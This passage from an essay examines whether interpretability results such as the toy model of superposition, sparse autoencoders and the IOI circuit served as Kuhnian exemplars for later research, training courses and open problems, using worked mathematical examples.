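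Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, changed the toy model more. Their network computes a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², instead of reconstructing its input. It has fewer neurons than there are features, and the neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. They kept the fraction of a dimension given to each feature, called it capacity, and treated it as a limited resource to divide among features. The network should divide it so that a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for any feature, except those important enough to have reached the maximum of 1 and those too unimportant to get any.

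For features with mean 0 and variance 1, this gives an exact answer. Let k be the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large when a feature is rare but strong. The best capacity is

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is the price of capacity that makes the total fit the available dimensions. With k = 11, a feature with vᵢ = 0.6λ gets 1.25 × 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.5 of a dimension. Features with vᵢ above λ get a whole dimension, and those below 0.2λ get nothing. If k is 3 or less, no feature is ever shared. A feature that is zero except with probability p, when it is ±1/√p, has k = 1/p, so in this model sharing begins only when features are active less than a third of the time.

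This passes the first test, because Scherlis and colleagues had to work out what "representing a feature" means when the network never outputs the feature. They also found that their networks arranged features in one large, loosely structured block instead of many small polytopes. The regular shapes therefore depend on the architecture, as the original team had suspected. But the two groups were in close contact, and Redwood Research had replicated many of the original experiments before publication. This early adaptation by colleagues is therefore weak evidence of how far the model spread.

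The sudden jumps during training attracted a different kind of theory. Chen and colleagues, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), asked whether they correspond to changes in which solution the data favour. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, gives each solution a score of roughly

NL + λ log N,

where N is the number of data points, L is the loss, and λ is now the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. The lowest score wins. If one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ higher by 1, the simpler solution wins up to about 650 data points and the more accurate one wins after that. With six features in two dimensions, every jump that Chen and colleagues observed in training went towards lower loss and higher λ, the direction such a crossover requires. Their plots of the scores suggested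 that a crossover exists for several of the jumps. The formula is only reliable for large N, and small constant terms can matter when the crossover comes early.

Other theorists have stayed closer to the original equations. Elhage and colleagues had asked whether any model of superposition has a closed-form solution. *The Persian Rug* (2024), which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites, used large-scale symmetries to solve such toy models. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) returns to the case of equal importance and tracks the number of represented features, r. If r is at most m, these features can all be at right angles. If r is between m and n, they must overlap, and the network still leaves some features out even though all are equally important. It represents every feature only after this partial phase. This work is setting reuse and puzzle-solving in Kuhn's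 sense, because it finds more exact answers using the same equations.

### From storage to computation

Language models compute with features as well as storing them. Elhage and colleagues had trained one network to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons, and it used superposition once the features were sparse enough. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) criticized existing theory for covering only networks that pass information through a bottleneck. They constructed a one-layer network that computes AND for every pair of m yes-or-no features, to within a small error, using on the order of m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and m^(2/3) is 100.

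Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute in superposition. For a broad class of tasks, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Representing m′ features without computing them can take as few as log m′ neurons. Because a network can store exponentially more features than it can compute, a theory of storage alone would badly overestimate what a layer can compute.

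Hänni and colleagues' construction seems to beat this limit, since it computes about m²/2 outputs with far fewer than m neurons. This is probably because computing every pair is one fixed task. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to networks that must also encode *which* pairs to combine, and that information takes up parameters.

Both results concern networks that people designed, so they leave open whether training produces computation in superposition. The attempt to answer that question is good evidence for an exemplar. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with one hidden layer to compute more ReLU functions than it had neurons, and called this compressed computation. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argued that the network only appeared to do this. The training targets had accidentally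 mixed the inputs, and a solution derived from that mixture alone reproduced the general shape of the loss curve, though not its lowest values.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then fixed the experiment by raising errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them. Under squared error, an error of 1 on one feature adds as much to the loss as errors of about 0.32 on ten features. Under the fourth power, it adds ten times as much, so a network can't do well by getting some features right and the rest wrong. To check their account of the trained network, the researchers replaced its weights with simple hand-designed binary codes, and the loss was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high.

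This sequence fits the second and fourth tests. The critics accepted that a small trained network with known features could provide the right kind of evidence, but argued that this one did not. The reply used the same form of demonstration with a different loss function.

### An explanation of scaling laws

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to study why. They made some features more frequent than others and added a way to control superposition, which the original lacked. They did this by reversing weight decay, which normally shrinks weights during training. This could push every Wᵢ towards length 1 and so increase superposition without changing the data.

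When superposition was weak, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss came from the ones it dropped. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs in proportion to 1/i^α with α above 1, the loss falls with the network's width m as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by 13%. When superposition was strong, every feature had a direction and the loss came from overlaps. If many more than m unit vectors share m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between them must be at least about 1/m, and a good arrangement keeps typical squared overlaps near that value. The loss then falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. This 1/m scaling held across many frequency distributions. For very uneven ones, Liu and colleagues observed that the loss fell faster, as 1/m^(2(α−1)), but they did not derive this rule.

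They then treated tokens as the features of real language models and the width of the residual stream as m. Across four families of models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

These exponents are close to the predicted 1, although the first falls short by more than twice its stated uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also report that the squared overlaps between the models' token vectors fall roughly as 1/m, but this adds little evidence because random vectors do the same. Depth is a harder problem, because wider models usually have more layers and the toy model has no transformer layers. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss from processing text probably falls at a similar rate to the loss from representing it, but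 they did not measure the two separately. They also leave open why language models would be in strong superposition without the reversed weight decay that the toy model needed.

Liu and colleagues, a group at MIT with no author in common with the 2022 paper, took its model of why neurons are hard to interpret and used it to explain why bigger models do better. This is template reuse whether or not the explanation holds. As with Bernoulli's tank, they had to decide what in the new problem corresponded to each part of the original model.

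### A known answer for parameter decomposition

Most later work on superposition decomposes activations, whereas parameter decomposition decomposes the network's weights. The aim is to find components that add up to the original weights, where each component is as simple as possible and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Each component is then a candidate for one of the network's mechanisms.

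The toy model gives this method something to find. In the smallest case,

[1, −1] = [1, 0] + [0, −1].

If only x₁ is active, we can delete the second component and the outputs are still x₁ and 0. Likewise, we can delete the first component if only x₂ is active. With more features, component c is a matrix with column c of W and zeros everywhere else. Braun and colleagues call these matrices "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms, so even in this toy model, deciding what counts as the correct decomposition involves some judgment.

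Their version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimates how much each component contributed to an output, then trains the components so that the few most important ones can reproduce that output by themselves. It recovered the expected mechanisms with a small error in the toy model of superposition and two other toy settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests a successor on the same toy model. This method learns how far it can randomly remove each component without harming the output. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it takes less compute than APD and is less sensitive to its settings. A third version, VPD, uses an adversary to choose which components to remove.

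Other researchers also use the toy model as a check. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) validates a new measure of superposition on it. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses it to confirm that sparse autoencoders recover known features better than single neurons do. All these studies use the model as a benchmark, as most later work uses the IOI task. The model trains quickly, and Anthropic published a notebook that reproduces the main figures, so convenience would explain much of the reuse.

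*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) is better evidence because it criticizes the benchmark. In the original toy model, features overlap but mechanisms do not, because each weight belongs to one column and so to one feature. A real network would waste most of its capacity if its circuits shared no weights. The paper therefore keeps the architecture and the data but trains the network to output AX, a mixture of the features X, where A is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. The mechanisms now have to share weights, so a method that only worked on separate columns would fail. Under the second test, this counts as criticism that applies the original's own standard, a known answer, more strictly.

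The survey gives two reasons for caution about the method. First, researchers have demonstrated it only on models of up to about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 language models for which large sets of sparse-autoencoder features have been published. Second, the method is appealing because it might separate a circuit's logic from interference between directions, but nobody has yet tested this on a network where the interference is known.

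### Features that researchers supply

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the features before training. Elhage and colleagues did so because they didn't know the true features of any real network. The toy model therefore shows that a network *can* store more features than it has dimensions, and when doing so is beneficial. It does not show what the features of a language model are, or even that the model's activations are made of sparse, separate features. Polysemantic neurons don't establish this either because, as Scherlis and colleagues point out, they also appear in a network without superposition if the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons.

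The toy model differs from real networks first in how a feature is defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property people can understand, or a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They had the third in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. In the toy model, each feature is an entry of the input x, so they didn't need to choose a definition there.

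Defenders can reply that this is the purpose of a toy model. Elhage and colleagues note that they can study superposition there because they know the features. Showing that something is possible also matters when the research would have ended if it were impossible. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the preprint of an Anthropic study first published in 2024, credits the toy model with showing that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations" and with triggering the search for feature directions in real models. This is a fair defence of the search, but the directions it finds need separate evidence.

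Some relevant evidence comes from a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe, which can only read information stored as directions, failed to recover whether each square held a black or a white piece. Chris Olah, an author of the 2022 paper, suggested that the model might still use directions but for different features. Neel Nanda then found directions that represent each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Changing the activations along these directions made the model play moves that were legal on the altered board. Olah's prediction could easily have failed, given the evidence at the time, so its success supports the assumption that features are directions. It is not evidence of superposition, and the first features that researchers tried were the wrong ones.

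## Sparse autoencoders and circuits built from their features

In their 2022 superposition paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested three ways to find the features of a real network: build models without superposition, recover the features after training with dictionary learning, or combine the two. Most early effort went into the second strategy, which produced the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

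### An older technique for a newer problem

Dictionary learning is about two decades older than the transformer. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field searched for a set of small image patterns from which they could rebuild any patch of a natural photograph by adding a few patterns together. The patterns they found resembled the ones that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In symbols, the problem is to find a dictionary D and a list of coefficients z such that

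h ≈ Dz, with few non-zero entries in z,

where h is the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe SAEs as a modern form of this method, with a network's activations as the data.

The superposition paper therefore contributed the problem that sparse autoencoders address, but not the technique itself. It gave researchers a reason to expect that activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, and the practice of testing a method on data whose features they already know.

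### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations by way of a long list of numbers, most of them zero. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients c, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

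c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc.

Each row of M is one direction in the dictionary, and there are usually more rows than x has numbers. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ cᵢ.

The first term is the copying error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes coefficients towards zero, and α sets its strength. Counting the non-zero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but a count has no useful gradient for training. Every direction is fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions.

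Suppose the activations are two-dimensional and the dictionary has three directions 120° apart, like the triangles in the toy model: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The biases are zero and α = 0.1.

- Suppose x = (2, 0), which is twice the first direction. Mx is (2, −1, −1), and the ReLU leaves (2, 0, 0). The copy is perfect, and the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.
- Suppose x = (1.5, 0.87), which is twice the first direction plus the second. Mx is now (1.5, 0, −1.5), so the SAE registers 1.5 of the first feature and none of the second. The copy is (1.5, 0), and the loss is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90. The right coefficients, (2, 1, 0), would have given 0.30.

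Classic dictionary-learning methods search for the best coefficients separately for each input and would come close to (2, 1, 0). An SAE has to compute them in one step, which makes it weaker. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classic methods but chose an SAE because it could handle the 8 billion activations they wanted to use. They also worried that a more powerful search might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, since its layers cannot run such a search either.

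With a single matrix M in both steps, the SAE performs the toy model's two operations in the opposite order, first recovering the features and then compressing them again. Sparse autoencoders already existed in the older literature, so the shared form is weak evidence that anyone copied it from the toy model.

### From synthetic data to language models

Better evidence comes from the first experiment. Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the company Conjecture, generated artificial activations from known features. They drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and added a few together at a time. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and made some tend to occur together. They then trained an SAE and scored it by

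(1/n) Σ_g max_f cos(f, g),

which takes each of the n true directions g, finds the most similar learned direction f, and averages the similarities. Elhage and colleagues had chosen features and observed how a network packed them together. Sharkey and colleagues packed the features themselves and tested whether a network could unpack them, which is a new problem in the form of the old one.

The SAE recovered nearly all the true directions across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features. This mildly surprised the researchers, because an SAE could have reconstructed the data well using the wrong directions. *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) repeated the result and released code, since the original code was proprietary.

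Sharkey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method had worked on a small language model. Nobody knew the model's true features, so they relied on three indirect signs: how many dictionary entries never became active, where the loss stayed flat as the penalty rose, and how well dictionaries of different sizes agreed. All three had pointed to good settings on the synthetic data, but they looked very different on the language model. Sharkey later wrote that the SAEs were probably undertrained. He also regretted publishing an estimate of over 100,000 features for a model with 256 dimensions, which readers took more seriously than he had intended.

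The two 2023 papers had clearer results. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They scored each feature by how well a language model could predict where else it would be active, using a description the same model had written from example texts. SAE features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. Scores varied widely between features, and the first five in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

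Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. One of the features they found responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds similarly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. SAE training uses only the activations, not what the model does with them, so this drop in performance is evidence that the model uses the feature. However, the team acknowledges that they picked this feature because it was easy to check.

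### Three defects and their repairs

The first defect follows from the loss function. A reader of the interim report worked out a case with a single feature whose true coefficient is 2. If the SAE outputs c and the penalty has weight 1, the loss is

(2 − c)² + c,

which is lowest at c = 1.5. In general the best output is too small by half the penalty weight. Sharkey had predicted this effect, now called shrinkage, and others had seen it in practice.

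To fix the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty, researchers separated whether a feature is active from how active it is. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses one set of encoder weights to switch features on and another to set their size. Their JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learns a threshold for each feature and passes anything above it unchanged. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. If the encoder produces 2.0, 0.4 and 1.2, a JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 0.5 outputs 2.0, 0 and 1.2, and a TopK SAE with k = 1 outputs 2.0, 0 and 0.

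Each repair created a smaller problem. JumpReLU's threshold has no useful gradient, so training needs an approximate one. TopK activates as many features for a simple input as for a complicated one. BatchTopK fixes this by applying the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more than k features and others fewer.

The second defect concerns how finely the dictionary divides features. In a dictionary with 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In one with 4,096 entries, they found three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled them until they found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. They called this feature splitting, and here the larger dictionary revealed a distinction they had not thought to look for.

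A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" includes part of its direction. David Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Anyone using the "starts with S" feature as a detector will miss the word. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and both should have coefficient 1. Two separate features then incur a penalty of 2α. One feature pointing halfway between them, with coefficient √2, produces the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41α. TopK doesn't prevent absorption, since merging the two features frees one of the k places.

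*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Bart Bussmann and colleagues, changes the training objective again. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and each has to reconstruct the activation without the entries outside it. The smallest dictionary has no room for a "short" feature, so it reconstructs best if "starts with S" stays active on that word. This reduces absorption, but the SAE reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately.

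The third defect is entries that never become active. In a badly tuned SAE they can take up 10 to 50% of the dictionary, according to Barez and colleagues. An entry that is always zero receives no gradient, so it can't recover. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such entries to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly, and others raise the penalty gradually at the start of training. In the 2022 work on synthetic data, inactive entries appeared when the dictionary was larger than the true number of features or the penalty was too strong, so Sharkey and colleagues hoped to use them to find the right dictionary size. For language models, researchers now mostly treat them as wasted capacity.

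### Scale without an agreed measure of success

Researchers quickly scaled the method to commercial models. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so other researchers no longer had to train their own.

By 2026 SAEs were a standard tool with known faults. Barez and colleagues report that researchers now use the original L1 version mainly as a baseline, and that no variant is best for every purpose. For models above 10 billion parameters, the main open collections are Gemma Scope and its successor for Gemma 3, and both use JumpReLU. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods as more direct when a researcher already knows which concept to look for.

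They also report that a better trade-off between sparsity and copying error does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks. This is a serious problem because many of the repairs improved that trade-off. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for a number to measure whether an SAE was working, but wrote that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They used four imperfect guides: whether the features made sense to them, how often the features were active, how well the SAE copied its input, and how it did on toy models. The usual scores may also be poor measures of what a network has learned, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar scores for trained and random networks.

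By the fourth test, the work on shrinkage is a good example of normal science, because researchers identified a failure, derived it from the loss function, and corrected it without abandoning the approach. In the one-feature case, they know the correct coefficient and can calculate the SAE's error. The work on splitting has no comparable standard, because whether a model has one base64 feature or three depends on what a feature is, and the field hasn't agreed on that. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that small dictionaries summarise it, but they took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

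SAE researchers often could not agree on whether a problem had been solved. They were doing normal science on the algorithm, but they had no test that would clearly show whether an SAE had achieved its goal of finding the model's own features. A fashion could sustain that kind of work for some time, because each new variant produces a publishable improvement on the usual scores.

### Sparse autoencoders on the IOI task

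One way to supply the missing test was to use a behaviour that researchers had already explained. Cunningham and colleagues took an IOI sentence, changed one name, and transferred the difference to the model through a few SAE features at a time:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ.

Here fⱼ is a dictionary direction, and cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are its coefficients on the original and changed sentences. They ranked the features with ACDC, the automated circuit search. In the 410-million-parameter model, SAE features moved the output a given distance towards the changed sentence's output with fewer and smaller edits than principal components did. But sparser dictionaries could not get as close to that output, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The experiment reuses the IOI setting and two methods from the circuit literature, but it compares SAEs only with directions that nobody expected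 to perform especially well.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a much harder comparison on GPT-2 small. From the published circuit, they took three attributes of each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which comes first. They computed a direction for each value of each attribute directly. The direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true minus the average over all prompts. The overall average plus the prompt's three directions, one per attribute, approximates any activation in the circuit.

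Changing Mary to Anna means subtracting one direction and adding another. Wherever the test was informative, this edit led the model to the same prediction as swapping in the real activation from a sentence about Anna more than 80% of the time. This supports the IOI study, because Wang and colleagues had inferred from patching what information the heads carry, and here the same three attributes were enough to control the circuit.

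Makelov and colleagues next tested SAEs against these directions. They describe their first test as analogous to the faithfulness and completeness tests of the IOI study. For sufficiency, they replace an activation a with the SAE's copy â and check whether the model can still do the task. For necessity, they replace it with

ā + (a − â),

the average activation plus whatever the SAE failed to copy. If the SAE has captured everything relevant, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone. SAEs that they trained on IOI sentences did clearly worse than the computed directions, though not disastrously. SAEs that they trained on general web text did worse again.

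The gap was larger for editing, where the computed directions need one swap. With two to six features, the IOI-trained SAEs could change which name comes first but could change the unrepeated name only slightly. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more features, and the edit then sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation. As a control, the team trained SAEs on IOI sentences with fixed random directions, and these did about as well as the web-text SAEs.

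The last comparison is damaging, but it mixes two differences, since the random-direction SAEs had the advantage of being trained on the task. Makelov and colleagues also did not tune their SAEs thoroughly. The computed directions come from attributes that people chose, so a dictionary that divided the same information in another useful way might look worse than it is. Makelov and colleagues allowed for this by letting the editing procedure pick any features, whatever their meaning. Many of the SAE features made sense and matched the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. A dictionary can therefore look convincing to someone reading its features and still give poor control of the model.

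The known IOI circuit also exposed a defect in the SAEs that nobody could have seen without it. One name mover uses both names to determine where to attend, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of settings, the SAEs found many features for individual unrepeated names but hardly any for repeated ones. Makelov and colleagues suspected that the features for unrepeated names hid the others because their directions were slightly longer. When they artificially shortened those directions, more features for the repeated name appeared. They then reproduced this effect, which they call feature occlusion, in simple toy models, which helped to explain it. This is a good result under the fourth test, and it depended on both of the earlier exemplars, the IOI circuit and the toy models.

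### Circuits made of features

The IOI circuit consists of whole attention heads, which may each do several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features instead. They estimated each feature's effect with the gradient approximations behind attribution patching, and scored the circuits by faithfulness and completeness, as Wang and colleagues had. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so a circuit made only of features would lose part of it. They adapted the approach by including the leftover error at each location as a separate component.

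They also used the circuits to reduce bias in a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when predicting professions from short biographies. People examined the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off the ones unrelated to profession, which removed most of the bias. By the first test, this is template reuse, although what counts as a part of the circuit has changed.

Transcoders deal with a different gap. An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network but doesn't explain how an MLP layer computes them. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input, again through sparse features:

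h_out ≈ W_out z + b_out, where z = ReLU(W_in h_in + b_in).

A transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP layer. Each of its features has a reading vector and a writing vector. The strength of the direct connection between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's writing vector and the later feature's reading vector, so it can be calculated without running the model on any text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues multiplied weight matrices for the same purpose in 2021. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda tried the method on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The task suits the method because its circuit relies on MLP layers.

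Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so a feature that persists through ten layers needs only one entry. The researchers replaced the MLP layers with these features and traced which features raised or lowered others on a particular prompt, producing a diagram called an attribution graph.

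In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is activation patching on features, and it tests the graph much as Wang and colleagues tested the attention heads in the IOI circuit. The team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

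The graphs rely on two simplifications. The first is an error correction at each layer, which makes the substitute match the original model exactly on the prompt. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match can't be used to judge how good the features are. Barez and colleagues point out that when Ameisen and colleagues removed the corrections, the substitute's top prediction agreed with that of the original 18-layer model only about half the time.

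The second simplification is to freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did this too, but they also showed where the patterns come from, which is most of the explanation for an induction head. An attribution graph can show that a head copied "leys" from earlier in the text without showing why the head attended to that position. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers began to address this by tracing attention scores back to pairs of features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, say that this work has made progress but that superposition across heads still tends to prevent simple explanations.

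### Transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI object that circuits made of SAE features hide complicated computation inside each feature, so the circuit may partly reflect the dictionary rather than the model. Leo Gao led the work on TopK SAEs a year earlier. The new paper returns to the first strategy of 2022, which was to train a model that is easier to understand from the start.

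Bricken and colleagues had abandoned a version of that strategy in which very few neurons are active at once. They explained why using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The neuron that responds to two contexts therefore gives a lower loss, even though the network has no superposition.

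Gao and colleagues made the connections sparse instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. As a result, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

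For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code. In the reverse test, deleting only the circuit ruined performance. The tasks are new, but the standards come from the circuit literature. For example, the reverse test is one case of the IOI study's completeness criterion.

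The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type.

The circuit for nested lists allowed a stronger test than the IOI study, because the failure it predicted is harder to guess without knowing the circuit. It finds the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold between them separates nested lists from flat ones. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

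A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position of its value. When the name appears again, a later head finds that position and copies the value. This is almost the induction circuit, with a variable and its value in place of a word and the word that follows it. The model learned this circuit in training, so it supports the original finding but is not an example of researchers reusing it.

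These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. They made a preliminary attempt to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with learned translations between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the dense model's answer, but a second example worked less well. They also acknowledge that many parts of their larger circuits still serve several functions, and that replacing parts with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

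Researchers in 2026 have used the sparse models as a new setting. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for an explanation of each single weight, a finer level than neurons and heads. It compares one of the OpenAI models, Pythia-70M (an ordinary language model), and a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed its two checks, far more than in the dense ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites both the OpenAI paper and the greater-than study, though the citations alone don't show what it borrowed from either. If the success with single weights depends on forcing the others to zero, researchers who want to explain an ordinary model still need a way to break it into parts, which is the problem SAEs were meant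 to solve.

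## Courses, software and lists of open problems

Newcomers to these problems first have to learn what a good answer looks like. Kuhn thought that students learn this by working through old solutions, and many exercises are built on the three results. By the third test, an exercise in which students rework the original problem is better evidence that a result is an exemplar than one that trains them to use the tools.

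### What learners do

The Anthropic team that discovered induction heads also wrote some of the first exercises on them, published at Transformer Circuits to accompany the team's 2021 paper on small transformers. Learners write out the weights of attention heads by hand, including those of an induction head. The team had found this useful for their own understanding, as a way of "not blurring over any confusions".

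A learner might mistakenly have the previous-token head write its record into the part of the residual stream that holds each token's own identity. In the text A B … A, the induction head at the second A would then match A both at the first A and at B, where the previous-token head recorded it. It couldn't distinguish "this is A" from "A came just before this". The record needs its own part of the residual stream, and the induction head has to search only that part. Anyone who tried to write the weights would also soon notice the mistake that two surveys made about the previous-token head.

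ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is an AI safety training programme with a free online curriculum. According to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, its interpretability chapter had 12 sets of exercises in August 2026. One introduces the field through induction heads, one covers IOI, and one covers superposition and SAEs. The rest include linear probes, a bracket classifier and the Othello model. In *New ARENA material*, the programme's staff recommend building a transformer before trying the newest exercises and say that the introductory set helps with some of them. None of the new exercises requires the IOI or superposition sets.

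Callum McDougall wrote much of the ARENA curriculum and led the copy-suppression study that answered a question left open by the IOI paper. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, he explains that he first wrote several versions of path patching and combined them to reproduce the IOI study's minimality results. Some versions were complicated, so students begin with the simplest, which patches from one component to the final residual stream. After that point, only the conversion to logits has to be recomputed. Wang and colleagues began their search with this same step.

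For superposition, McDougall started from Anthropic's notebook, and his early exercises were little more than its code with a few lines removed. He later noticed that the notebook calculated each feature's share of a dimension inside a plotting function, where students would never see it, so he made the calculation a separate exercise.A pentagon provides a good check on a student's code. If five features have directions of length 1 that point to its corners, each has two neighbours at 72° and two at 144°. A feature's share is then 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all five directions, including its own. That sum is

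1 + 2 cos² 72° + 2 cos² 144° ≈ 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5,

so each feature gets 1/2.5, or 2/5, of a dimension. This is one of the fractions at which the scores clustered in the original experiment, and a student who has done the sum knows why. In a bonus section of *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders*, students go on to replicate the later paper on double descent. They therefore work through the original problem and then one modelled on it, much as Kuhn's students go from falling bodies to pendulums.

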